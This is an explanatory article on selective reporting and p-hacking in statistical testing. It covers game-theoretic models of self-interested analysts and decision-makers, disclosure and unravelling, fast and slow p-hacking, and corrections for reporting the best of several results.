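# Selective reporting of statistical tests by interested analysts, and how decision-makers can defend against it

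## What is selective reporting, and why is it a problem of incentives?

Selective reporting means showing only some of one's true results, chosen because they are favourable. It causes the most trouble when someone has to act on a statistical test, such as a regulator who approves drugs, an editor who picks papers for a journal, or a reader deciding whether to believe a claim. The analyst who ran the tests usually gains if the answer is yes, and the decision-maker sees only what the analyst reports. The report can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because nobody outside knows how many other numbers there were to choose from.

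Economists and statisticians model selective reporting as a game between an *analyst* and a *decision-maker*. The analyst sees the data, chooses what to report and gains from a favourable decision. The decision-maker acts on the report. The model uses a few ideas from statistics, which a single drug trial can illustrate.

### One trial, one test

A company has a new pill for high blood pressure. It gives the pill to 100 patients at one hospital and a placebo (a dummy pill) to 100 others, then compares the average fall in blood pressure in the two groups. The company hopes to reject the *null hypothesis*, which here is the claim that the pill works no better than the placebo.

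Even a useless pill will show some difference from a placebo, because no two groups of patients are alike. Suppose chance differences between groups of this size are typically about 2 points of blood pressure. Statisticians call this figure the standard error. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives the *test statistic*. If patients on the pill improve by 4 points more than patients on the placebo, the statistic is 2.

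The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. For a statistic of 2 it is about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the pill is useless and measures how surprising the data would then be, so it is a mistake to read the result as a 2.3% chance that the pill is useless, as many people do. The American Statistical Association warned against this misreading in 2016, in a set of six principles that appear in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Another of the six is that "proper inference requires full reporting and transparency".

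The *critical value* is the level the statistic must exceed for the regulator to reject the null hypothesis, and researchers call a result above it "statistically significant". With a critical value of 1.645, a useless pill passes 5% of the time. That 5% is the test's *size*, or type 1 error rate. The test's *power* is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. If the pill really lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than the placebo, the statistic will scatter around 2.5 and exceed 1.645 about 80% of the time, so the power against an effect that large is about 80%. Raising the critical value lowers both size and power, so a regulator who wants fewer useless drugs on the market must reject more good ones or demand bigger trials.

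### The best of ten hospitals

All of that holds for a single trial which the company reports whatever it shows. Now let the company run the same trial at ten hospitals, and let the pill be useless. Each trial has a 95% chance of correctly failing to reject. The trials are independent, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. In the remaining 40% of cases at least one hospital produces a significant result, and the company can send that one to the regulator. For *k* independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*:

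| Independent tests of a useless pill | Chance that at least one is significant at 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | over 99% |

The company can do this without ten hospitals, because one trial usually measures several outcomes, such as strokes, heart attacks and symptoms, and each is another chance of a lucky result. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017), a draft from the US drug regulator that became final in 2022, tells companies that the false-positive rate rises when success on any one of several main outcomes would count as proof. It asks them to choose the main outcomes before the trial's results are reported.

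The table overstates the problem when the tests are correlated. Ten analyses of the same patients tend to succeed or fail together, and if they were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one test with a 5% error rate. The economist Edward Glaeser makes this point about the same formula in *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods* (2006), but he adds that an analyst can also choose how to clean the data and which form of equation to fit, which pushes the error rate back up.

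Picking the winner also exaggerates the size of the effect. If the pill does nothing at any of the ten hospitals, the best of the ten will on average still sit about 1.54 standard errors above zero, which in this example is a fall in blood pressure of some 3 points. (Glaeser uses an approximation that gives 1.72.)

If the regulator knew that the company had run ten trials, it could bring the overall error rate back to about 5% by requiring the best one to pass at the 0.5% level. It can't make this correction because the report omits *k*, the number of trials run.

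### What counts as selective reporting

*Fishing, Commitment, and Communication* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2013) defines fishing as deciding whether to report a result based on how it came out. For example, a researcher can count a flock of sheep by counting heads, or by counting legs and dividing by four. Either method is fine, but a researcher who tries both and reports whichever gives the bigger flock is fishing. Running many tests is not fishing in itself. Suppose a researcher plans to measure twenty outcomes and to call a treatment effective if any one of them is significant. This is a bad test, but it is not fishing, because everyone can see the rule and work out its error rate. With independent outcomes tested at the 5% level, it would find an effect 64% of the time when there is none. A researcher who carefully corrects for multiple tests within each of two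 families of outcomes, however, is still fishing if they report only the family that came out better.

The more familiar word is *p-hacking*, which covers both selective reporting and repeated analysis when the aim is statistical significance.

Selective reporting differs from fabrication, in which an analyst reports numbers that the data never produced. In most of the theory, the analyst can hide results but cannot alter them. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess build that restriction into their model and leave fraud out (Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*). Someone who re-runs the analysis behind an invented table can find that the numbers don't match, but the numbers in a selectively reported table will match. Glaeser therefore expects replication to do much more against misrepresented figures than against *data mining*, the search through a data set for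 relationships that look strong.

*Selective publication* is journals' tendency to favor significant results, whatever the analyst does. If ten statisticians each run one honest test of a useless pill, and journals print only the significant findings, the reader faces what Glaeser calls the equivalent of one researcher choosing the best of ten. Selective publication needs a different remedy from selective reporting, because these statisticians already report everything and a rule requiring them to do so would change nothing.

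Much good research starts with a pattern that nobody was looking for, and Glaeser argues that the best amount of data mining is not zero, since nobody could test and publish every conceivable hypothesis. Chen (2025) goes further in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, arguing that with today's very large data sets, economists typically do better to look at the data first and theorise afterwards. An analyst who explores the data and says so has not reported selectively, but this disclosure helps only readers who know how to use it. The econometrician Edward Leamer complains that a full log of every model an analyst tried, with no method for discounting the conclusion, is "transparency without accountability" (Leamer, in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*).

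### Two parties who want different things

Kasy and Spiess use three examples throughout most of their theory. A drug company wants to sell its product, and the regulator wants to protect patients. An author wants to get published, and the editor wants to print only studies of effects large enough to be interesting. A researcher wants to reject a hypothesis, and the reader wants a valid test of it. In each example, the analyst always prefers more approval, publication or rejection, while the decision-maker's preference depends on the truth.

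The analyst can hide results because of *plausible deniability*. Outsiders cannot see the *available results*, meaning the set of results the analyst obtained. If an application has no result from the fourth hospital, the trial there may have gone badly, or the hospital may never have enrolled a patient. If the regulator knew which trials had taken place, it could refuse any application that left one out, which would solve the problem.

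In game theory, a *best response* is the action that serves one party best, given what the other is doing. If the regulator approves any pill with one significant trial, the company's best response is to submit the trial from the hospital with the strongest result and withhold the rest.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which neither party can gain by changing its behaviour alone. It need not involve deception. In a small model of Glaeser's, a finding has a true strength *R*, which readers cannot see. By putting in effort *E*, the researcher makes it look stronger by *f*(*E*), so readers see *R* + *f*(*E*). The researcher's payoff is the strength that readers credit, multiplied by the importance of the question, θ, minus the effort. Readers know all this, so they work out the effort *E\** that maximises this payoff, subtract *f*(*E\**) from what they see, and arrive at *R* exactly.

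Selective reporting doesn't fool readers, but the researcher still has an incentive to do it. Readers would subtract the same amount from an honest result, which would then look weaker than it is. So the researcher keeps adding effort until the credit from one more unit just offsets the burden of making it, at θ*f*′(*E\**) = 1, and all the effort is wasted. Important questions attract more of this effort, so their results deserve more scepticism. Readers can recover the truth only if they know how much a given effort can achieve. When a new research technique leaves them unsure of that, they cannot subtract the right amount, and they lose some of the information in the finding.

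*Commitment* means fixing a decision rule in advance and applying it even if another choice later looks better. Say the regulator announces that it will approve the pill only if the company reports results from all ten hospitals. The company reports nine, all excellent, and says the tenth never started. Approval now looks sensible, and patients might well benefit. But if companies expect the regulator to give way, they will learn to leave out their worst hospital, and the announcement will have achieved nothing. In the model of Kasy and Spiess, the decision-maker therefore moves first and commits to a rule, and the analyst then reports whichever selection of results does best under that rule.

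Defences against selective reporting are unnecessary when one person both analyses the data and makes the decision. A doctor who runs ten small trials to decide what to prescribe gains nothing by ignoring nine of them, because she would only prescribe worse. Kasy and Spiess write that such people have no reason to "cheat themselves", provided that they are rational and their preferences stay stable over time. Someone who wants the exciting answer today but will regret it tomorrow might want to restrict their own choices in advance. Kasy and Spiess mention this as a separate argument but don't pursue it.

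Kasy and Spiess prove that if the analyst and the decision-maker have the same objective, the decision-maker can make the best possible decision even when the analyst says nothing until the data are in. The analyst looks at all the data and recommends what both of them want. Statements made before the data arrive, such as a pre-analysis plan (a document that specifies in advance how the analyst will turn the data into a test), help only when the analyst has both private information and interests that differ from the decision-maker's.

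Selective reporting may also come from honest error. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, thought that the search for a pleasing model is "often well intentioned", and Humphreys and colleagues show how an honest researcher can slip. Suppose two tests of the same claim give one positive and one negative result. If better tests detect real effects more often, the researcher can reasonably infer that the positive test is probably the better one, and may then rely on it alone and quote its 5% error rate. But if the claim is false and the tests are independent, the chance of getting one positive and one negative result is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

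An analyst who makes this mistake will mislead even a decision-maker whose goals they share completely. The proof about shared objectives does not cover this case, because it assumes a rational analyst. Incentives are therefore only part of the problem. Better statistical training would not fix that part and might make it worse, since a well-trained analyst with something to gain is better at finding a favorable result.

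### Where the idea came from

Concern about selective publication came first. In 1959 Theodore Sterling's *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences* described fields in which research without significant results goes unpublished. Other investigators, unaware of that research, repeat the study until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. Sterling feared that a substantial part of the literature in such a field could consist of false conclusions. Glaeser dates the literature on this problem to Sterling and the economist Gordon Tullock, who took up the subject the same year.

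Leamer shifted attention from selection by journals to selection by analysts. As a graduate student at Michigan in the late 1960s, he watched economists try version after version of a model of the national economy, then teach a theory that assumed the right model was known before anyone saw the data. By 1974 he was working out how much to discount evidence from a model built after a first look at the data. In the 1983 article he described the normal practice as fitting "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and reporting the one or several that pleased the researcher, after which the textbook guarantees lose their meaning.

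Glaeser's 2006 essay focused on researchers' incentives. He observed that economists assume opportunism "in almost every walk of life other than our own", yet use statistical methods as if researchers were saints. He wanted methods designed for researchers who try to get the results they want. He argued that few existed because they nearly always make findings look less significant, which gives researchers who benefit from significant results a reason not to use them.

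## How does an analyst who wants a rejection choose what to report?

Designing a test for self-interested analysts first requires knowing what they will do with their results. Kasy and Spiess work this out in an example with only two results.

### Two sites and a naive reader

An analyst tries to run the same experiment at two sites. The estimates *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent and normally distributed around the true effect θ, each with a standard error of 1. The null hypothesis is that the treatment does nothing or does harm (θ ≤ 0). The analyst obtains *X*₁ with probability 0.9 and *X*₂ with probability 0.5. Whether a site delivers a result does not depend on the result's value or on whether the other site delivers. The decision-maker knows these probabilities but cannot see which sites delivered. The analyst can see this and can hide any result without penalty.

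The *naive reader* is a decision-maker who assumes the analyst has reported every result. Given one estimate, this reader rejects the null if it exceeds 1.645. Given both, the reader rejects if their sum divided by √2 exceeds 1.645. (The sum of two independent estimates has a variance of 2, and dividing by √2 brings the variance back to 1.) For *k* reported results, the reader divides their sum by √*k* and uses the same threshold. If the report were complete, this would be the most powerful test of size 5%.

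An analyst who has both results can show *X*₁ alone, *X*₂ alone or the pair. The best response is to show whichever of these passes, if any does:

| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Pooled statistic | What the analyst shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.06 | *X*₁ only |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.77 | Both |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.91 | *X*₁ or both, since either passes |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.34 | It makes no difference |

An analyst who cares about the size of the statistic as well as about passing the test will hide even some positive results. If the larger estimate is *a* > 0, adding the smaller one raises the pooled statistic only if the smaller one exceeds (√2 − 1)*a*, or about 0.41*a*. For example, if the larger estimate is 2.4, adding a second estimate below about 1.0 lowers the pooled statistic.

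Suppose the treatment has no effect, so θ = 0. At least one estimate passes on its own 9.75% of the time, as with any two independent tests at the 5% level. The analyst also gets a rejection when neither estimate passes alone but the pair does, as in the second row of the table, which adds about 1.3 percentage points. An analyst who has both results therefore gets a false rejection about 11% of the time. The rate would be 5% if they always reported both, so more than half of these errors come from being able to hide a result.

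Both sites deliver results 45% of the time, exactly one does 50% of the time, and neither does the remaining 5% of the time. An analyst with only one result has nothing to choose between, so the naive reader's error rate is the advertised 5%. With both results it is 11%, so the average across all three cases is 0.45 × 11% + 0.50 × 5%, or about 7.5%.

This error grows quickly with the number of results. Kasy and Spiess repeat the calculation with ten sites whose chances of delivering a result are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 0.9. When θ = 0, the naive reader rejects close to half the time.

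This is much worse than reporting only the best result. Seven of the ten sites deliver on average, and the best of seven independent results passes only about 30% of the time. The rest of the analyst's chance of passing comes from pooling the good results and dropping the bad ones. Seven results of pure noise typically include three or four positive ones, which average about 0.8. Four results of 0.8 add up to 3.2, and dividing by √4 gives 1.6, just short of the critical value. So an analyst who only leaves out the negative results needs just slight luck to pass. The best report is also easy to find. However many results the analyst shows, the highest ones are the best choice, so the analyst can rank the results and try the top one, the top two and so on. With ten results, that takes ten attempts, although there are 1,023 possible reports.

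Having more results to choose from usually makes a report more misleading, but not always, because a longer list may also contain better evidence. Keane, Neal and Vu (2026), in *Instrument Hacking*, study a method that economists use when a plain regression can't separate causation from correlation. The method relies on an *instrument*, a factor that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Analysts often try several instruments and report the one with the most favourable statistics. Keane and colleagues show that this biases the median estimate towards the plain regression's result, which the method is meant to avoid. If all the instruments are equally strong, the bias grows with each one the analyst can try. If some are stronger than others, a longer list can help, because the analyst may pick a stronger one. In simulations that use the strengths found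 in published work, however, the bias still grew with every added instrument.

### Fast and slow p-hacking

In the two-site example, the analyst gets results by chance and can hide them without penalty. Real analysts can also search for a better result, though this takes time or money or hurts their reputation. How they search affects which results get published.

Simonsohn (2020), in *p-hacking fast and slow*, distinguishes slow p-hacking, which changes the p-value a little at a time, from fast p-hacking, which changes it a lot from one attempt to the next. In slow p-hacking, an analyst with 25,000 observations and a p-value of 0.09 might drop 57 observations and rerun the regression. The data are nearly the same, so the new p-value will be close to the old one. For fast p-hacking, Simonsohn imagines an experiment that tries 14 ways of getting people to vacuum their couch more often. Comparing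 one pair of groups might give a p-value of 0.72, and another pair 0.001. If the treatments do nothing, the p-values from two independent tests differ by 33 percentage points on average. Hiding one of two independent sites is fast p-hacking.

Slow p-hacking, in which an analyst approaches 0.05 in small steps, produces a cluster of p-values just below 0.05. Fast p-hacking produces no such cluster, because a lucky draw can land anywhere below 0.05. Simonsohn simulated both, with each raising the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, and only slow p-hacking produced a cluster. A field whose results do not cluster at the threshold may therefore be as unreliable as one whose results do. Simonsohn suspects that slow p-hacking is more common in observational research and fast p-hacking in experiments, but he calls this an unanswered empirical question.

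Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, turn the distinction into a model in which an analyst pays for each kind:

1. The analyst draws an estimate at random around the true effect. This first draw is free.
2. The analyst may draw again from the same distribution, as if repeating the experiment from scratch. Each new draw costs more than the one before. This is fast p-hacking.
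3. The analyst picks one estimate and may shift it, or shrink its standard error, before reporting. The cost rises more and more steeply with the size of the change. This is slow p-hacking.
4. The journal publishes a significant result with probability 1 and an insignificant one with probability 1/δ. A δ of 1 means that the journal doesn't care about significance, and a δ of 10 means that insignificant results have a tenth of the chance.

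The analyst gains *V* from a publication, so their expected payoff is *V* times the probability of publication, minus the costs of any shift and any extra draws. Cai and colleagues take the journal's rule as given and do not study which rule would best limit manipulation.

In Cai and colleagues' version of slow p-hacking, the analyst can report a number other than the one they first obtained, which Kasy and Spiess do not allow. The change in the number stands for many small decisions about outliers, cutoffs and how to transform a variable. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics would also describe an analyst who falsified a small part of the data.

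### How far the analyst goes

An analyst whose estimate is already significant reports it and stops, because publication is already as likely as it can be. For any other analyst, reaching significance is worth *V*(1 − 1/δ), the value of a publication multiplied by the increase in its probability.

Suppose first that only slow p-hacking is possible. Reaching the threshold takes very little effort for a near miss and more effort as the distance grows. Analysts whose estimates lie between some cutoff and the threshold therefore shift them exactly to the threshold, because going further would take more effort and bring no benefit. Analysts further away report what they found. A more selective journal makes reaching the threshold more valuable, which moves the cutoff further from it. Cai and colleagues assume that moving an estimate from zero to the threshold takes more effort than a publication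 is worth, so nobody reverses the sign of a result.

If only fast p-hacking is possible, the analyst weighs the cost of another draw against the chance that it succeeds. Cai and colleagues assume that the analyst believes the true effect is zero throughout, so they don't have to model what the analyst learns along the way. (Their results also hold if the analyst knows the true effect.) An analyst with this belief thinks a new draw has a 5% chance of being significant in one direction or the other, so the draw is worth 0.05 × *V*(1 − 1/δ). When δ is 10, the analyst will draw again only if it costs less than 4.5% of the value of a publication. They stop at the first significant result or when the next draw costs too much. A higher critical value can partly offset the effect of stopping at the first significant result.

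An analyst who can both draw new estimates and shift them keeps drawing until the best estimate so far is close enough to the threshold, then shifts it the rest of the way if that is worth the effort. Each draw takes more effort than the last, so the analyst settles for estimates they would have passed over earlier. They leave the shift until last because its outcome is certain and a new draw might make it unnecessary.

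### Why the published average can go either way

If the true effect is positive and significant results are more likely to be published, the average published estimate is too high even when no analyst p-hacks. Cai and colleagues define bias as the difference between that average and the true effect, and ask whether p-hacking increases or reduces it.

Fast p-hacking widens the gap except at two extremes. Each new draw comes from the same distribution as the first, so significant results found by redrawing are as large, on average, as those found at the first attempt. But redrawing leaves fewer analysts with insignificant results, which would have pulled the published average back down. The gap doesn't widen if a journal hardly favours significance, because analysts then have no reason to draw again, or if it never publishes insignificant results, because those would have been left out anyway.

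Slow p-hacking turns insignificant results into significant ones, which raises the average. But the converted results sit exactly at the threshold, the lowest value a significant result can have, so they lower the average among significant results. Cai and colleagues prove that slow p-hacking increases the bias when selection is weak enough and reduces it when selection is strong enough.

A simple version of the model, with made-up numbers, shows the switch. Let the true effect be 1 and the standard error 1, and let the journal favour only positive estimates above 1.96. The analyst can shift the estimate but not the standard error. A shift of size *d* costs *d*² times the value of a publication, so a shift of a full standard error would use up the whole gain. The average published estimate is then:

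| Chance that the journal prints an insignificant result, relative to a significant one | No p-hacking | Slow p-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 5% | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| 1% | 2.41 | 2.12 |
| 0% | 2.49 | 2.13 |

When the journal publishes 80% of insignificant results, analysts shift estimates between about 1.51 and 1.96 up to 1.96. This raises the published average, because the journal would have published most of these estimates at their original values. When it publishes none, shifting lowers the average, because it adds results of 1.96 to originally significant estimates that average 2.49. Every average in the table is still above the true effect of 1. Fast p-hacking does not lower the average in this way. When the journal publishes 10% of insignificant results, allowing one easy redraw instead of a shift would raise the average from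 1.90 to about 2.2.

When analysts can use both slow and fast p-hacking, the combination increases the bias if selection is very weak and reduces it if selection is very strong. Slow p-hacking determines the outcome at these extremes because the effect of fast p-hacking vanishes there. In between, the general model gives no clear answer. The model also implies that banning fast p-hacking never increases the bias, but banning slow p-hacking increases it if journals are selective enough, because the shifted results no longer dilute the exaggerated ones.

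*Optional stopping*, in which an analyst keeps adding participants and checking the result along the way, can also reduce bias. In the simulations in *The Impact of Publication Bias and Single and Combined p-Hacking Practices*, it sometimes did so because it led to larger samples. Most of the other practices increased bias, and in the small studies of small effects that are common in psychology, publication bias did more harm than any one of them alone.

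### Nudges and development aid

To find out whether both outcomes occur in practice, Cai and colleagues fitted a version of the model to two bodies of research. The first concerns nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option. From a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, they kept 328 studies from published papers and took the most significant estimate from each. They estimate that journals print other results at about 8% of the rate for positive significant ones. The average published effect is 0.53 standard deviations. They estimate that the true average is 0.17, and that selective publication alone would have produced an average of 0.96. On these estimates, p-hacking reduced the bias by 54%, from 0.79 to 0.36. The test statistics in this literature pile up at 1.96, which would be expected if slow p-hacking were common.

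The second application uses data that Doucouliagos and Paldam assembled from 113 papers on whether development aid raises economic growth. These results show no obvious pile at the threshold. The average published estimate, measured as a partial correlation, is 0.185. The model estimates that the true average is −0.113, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that the published average would have been 0.121 under selection alone. By these estimates, p-hacking made the bias 27% larger. Doucouliagos and Paldam had argued that aid researchers choose their control variables to get positive, significant estimates, and Cai and colleagues suggest that this may work like fast p-hacking.

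Cai and colleagues infer both figures from the most extreme results, because nobody can see what journals would have printed if analysts had not p-hacked. They assume that slow p-hacking never pushes a test statistic above 4, so results above 4 come only from honest draws and redraws. They also assume that true effects are normally distributed across studies and unrelated to the studies' precision, which lets them work back from the extreme results to the rest. They further assume that analysts redraw at most once and that journals favour only positive significant results.

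The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of 4 as the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 3 shrinks the reduction in bias for nudges from 54% to about 19%, and the difference that p-hacking makes is no longer statistically significant. Raising it to 5 increases the reduction to about 68%. For aid, the increase in bias ranges from about 22% to 93% over the same cutoffs. Cai and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to these choices, which is true of the effect's direction but not its size. The aid result also becomes much less certain when they let journals treat significant negative results differently from insignificant ones. The estimated difference hardly changes, but its standard error grows tenfold.

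The assumption of a normal distribution is a bigger worry. Simonsohn raised a related objection to an earlier study of p-hacking in economics, which compared published test statistics with a smooth curve that had a single hump. If some tests examine effects that are zero and others examine large ones, the distribution of test statistics can have two humps, and fitting one hump to it makes results seem to be missing when nobody has hidden any. Cai and colleagues assume a single hump for the true effects rather than the test statistics, but the risk is similar. If some nudges work well and most do nothing, the extreme results are a poor guide to what the middle of the distribution should look like.

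Cai and colleagues warn that their results, even if correct, do not make p-hacking desirable, because they measure only the average published estimate and leave out false positives, public trust in science and researchers' career incentives. In the 5% row of the table above, slow p-hacking brings the published average closer to the truth. But if the treatment did nothing, the same behaviour would raise the share of studies that report a significant benefit from 2.5% to about 16%.

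## Can a sceptical reader work out what has been withheld?

A naive reader assumes every report is complete, while a sceptical reader knows what the analyst wants and asks why a result is missing. Under the right conditions, this suspicion alone leads the analyst to disclose every result, so the decision-maker needs no disclosure rule.

### Why silence can give everything away

Suppose an analyst holds one result, a score between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and gains when readers think the score is higher. The analyst can show the score or say nothing, but cannot alter it. If readers treat silence as neutral, they will guess 0.5, the average. Every analyst with a score above 0.5 then does better by showing it. Only analysts with scores below 0.5 stay silent, so readers should guess 0.25. Now analysts with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 do better by showing them, and the guess falls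 to 0.125. This continues until readers take silence to mean a score of 0 and everyone with a higher score has shown it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

The argument goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom considers a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but every statement must be true. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld data are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

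A regulator who knows that a company ran its trial at ten hospitals can reason the same way. If the application covers only nine, the regulator assumes that the results at the tenth were as bad as possible, so the company does better to report them unless they really were that bad. The regulator doesn't have to commit to rejecting incomplete applications, because this assumption already makes them look bad on their merits.

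Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, lists three conditions that the argument needs. First, readers must be able to verify what they see, or they would have no reason to believe a high score. Second, disclosure must be free. If showing a score costs 0.1, analysts with scores below 0.2 stay silent, because readers then assume that silent analysts average 0.1, and a score of 0.2 is worth only 0.1 after the cost. Third, everyone must know that the analyst has a result. Readers must also know whether the analyst wants a high or a low score, since an analyst who wants a low one could be staying silent to hide a high one.

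### When the result may not exist

In research, the condition that usually fails is that everyone knows a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove having none, so managers with bad news can pass themselves off as managers with no news.

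Return to the score between 0 and 1, and let *q* be the chance that the analyst has no score at all. Analysts with a score below some threshold *t* will hide it. A silent analyst is then one of two kinds:

- With probability *q* the analyst has nothing, and the best guess about the unmeasured score is 0.5.
- With probability (1 − *q*)*t* the analyst is hiding a score, which averages *t*/2.

When the analyst reports nothing, readers estimate the score as the weighted average of 0.5 and *t*/2. An analyst whose score is exactly *t* must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so this average must equal *t*. That gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, so *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). If the analyst has a score half the time, the threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

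| Chance that a score exists | Analysts hide scores below | Share of silent analysts who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | – |

Unravelling returns slowly as readers become more certain that an analyst has a score. Even when 99% of analysts have one, those whose scores fall in the bottom 9% of the range can still hide them.

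The sceptical reader is right on average. When half of all analysts have a score, the reader guesses that a silent analyst's score is 0.41, which is the correct average for silent analysts. But the reader cannot tell which of them are hiding a score. The hidden scores average 0.21, about half the reader's guess. Analysts who never had a score would be rated 0.5 if they could prove it, but they are rated 0.41 because others hide low scores.

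### Large data sets with rows missing

An analyst with many results can hide some and show others, so the reader has more than silence to interpret. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies an analyst who holds a large data set and can delete any observations but cannot invent new ones. Readers do not know how much data the analyst started with. In one example, the analyst wants to convince readers that a weather-forecasting algorithm is good. Applied to 1,000 forecasts from a good algorithm and 1,500 from a poor one, Gao's probabilities give these records:

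| Outcome | Good algorithm, 1,000 forecasts | Poor algorithm, 1,500 forecasts | Deletions that make the poor record match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Forecast rain, it rained | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 100 | 450 | 350 |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 100 | 150 | 50 |

The owner of the poor algorithm can produce exactly the record of a good one by deleting 500 forecasts. The deleted forecasts include 100 correct ones, because a good algorithm's record would not contain so many correct predictions of rain alongside 600 correct predictions of dry days.

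This deception shrinks the data set that can be reported. The poor algorithm needs one and a half times as much data as the good one to produce the same report, because it gets correct dry forecasts only 40% of the time, against 60% for the good one. Gao proves that this ratio, taken for whichever outcome makes it largest, is the only feature of the two distributions that affects what readers can infer.

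Readers can therefore judge a report by its size. Gao calls the amount of data an analyst needs in order to bring readers to a given belief the *burden of proof*. Suppose readers begin by thinking that good and poor algorithms are equally likely. Let the amount of data vary from nothing to some maximum, with amounts near half the maximum the most common. If every analyst submits as much as possible in the proportions of a good algorithm, readers should conclude:

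| Size of the report, as a share of the maximum | Probability that the algorithm is good |
|---|---|
| One third or less | 31% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| Two thirds or more | 100% |

An analyst who wants readers to be 57% confident that an algorithm is good must report half the maximum amount of data. The owner of a good algorithm needs exactly that much data to do this, while the owner of a poor one needs three quarters of the maximum. A poor algorithm cannot produce a convincing report larger than two thirds of the maximum, so a larger report shows that the algorithm is good. The owner of a good algorithm who has little data shows everything and still leaves readers only 31% confident, down from 50% at the start. Selective reporting benefits people with plenty of data and something to hide, at the expense of honest people with little data.

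With more than two grades of quality, a better product can end up with a lower rating than a worse one. Gao adds a medium algorithm that is right more often than the poor one but seldom misses rain. A good algorithm forecasts dry weather before rain 10% of the time, and the medium one does so only 5% of the time. The medium algorithm's owner needs enough of these mistakes to imitate the good algorithm's record, and so needs twice as much data as the good algorithm's owner. The poor algorithm's owner needs only one and a half times as much, and with a full data set gets a higher rating than the medium algorithm's owner.

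Gao's analysts always submit a record that could be complete, so nobody can detect the deletions from the published data alone. To detect them, readers need some independent idea of how much data the analyst should have. Unflattering results don't prove that a report is complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) considers a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can cut off the early part of the record but cannot drop weeks from the middle. In equilibrium the manager sometimes leaves in early losing weeks that could have been cut. If everyone with a poor record showed nothing, showing nothing would look so bad that managers with slightly poor records would rather show them.

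Gao assumes that data sets are so large that chance plays no part, so any analyst with data knows the truth. This assumption fits a company that understands its own product better than it fits a researcher looking for patterns in noise. Gao also shows that the decision-maker does as well by reading sceptically as by announcing a fixed response to each report in advance. But this result assumes the decision-maker knows how likely the analyst is to have each amount of data. A decision-maker who doesn't know may prefer a rule, fixed in advance, that holds up in the worst case.

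### Correcting for the best of several

Where luck does matter, a reader who knows how many results the analyst had can learn more from the highest one than from one chosen at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare these two cases in *Strategic Sample Selection*.

If an analyst has two independent estimates of the same effect, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and shows only the higher one, that estimate will on average be 0.56 above the true effect. A reader who knows this can subtract 0.56, and the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.68. It is therefore more precise than a single estimate reported without selection. The table also shows the power of a test against an effect of 2.5 standard errors, as in the blood pressure example, with each critical value set to give a size of 5%.

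| What the reader sees | Bias to subtract | Remaining variance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result, no selection | 0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| The better of two | 0.56 | 0.68 | 91% |
| The average of both | 0 | 0.50 | 97% |
| The best of ten | 1.54 | 0.34 | over 99% |
| The average of ten | 0 | 0.10 | over 99% |

Full reporting is still better. Selection helps only in comparison with seeing the same number of results chosen at random.

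The gain comes from the shape of the normal distribution, whose upper tail thins out quickly. The best of several results almost always falls in a narrow band above the truth, so a reader can infer a lot about the truth from it. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection makes the reported result less informative because the best result varies more than a single result. If a single result has a variance of 1, the better of two has a variance of 1.25 and the best of ten 1.55. The power of a correctly adjusted 5% test against an effect of 2 also falls, from 37% with one random result to 34% with the better of two.

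The *Gumbel distribution* is the boundary between noise for which selection helps the reader and noise for which it hurts. With Gumbel noise, the best of *k* results has exactly the same distribution as a single result, moved up by the logarithm of *k*, so the reader can subtract that amount and neither gains nor loses. Di Tillio and colleagues give the general condition in terms of *F*(*x*), the probability that the noise is below *x*. A larger choice always helps the reader if the curve log(−log *F*) bends downwards throughout, and always hurts if it bends upwards throughout. For Gumbel noise the curve is a straight line. If the noise is normal and the analyst could choose from an unlimited number of results, the reader would learn the truth exactly from a single report.

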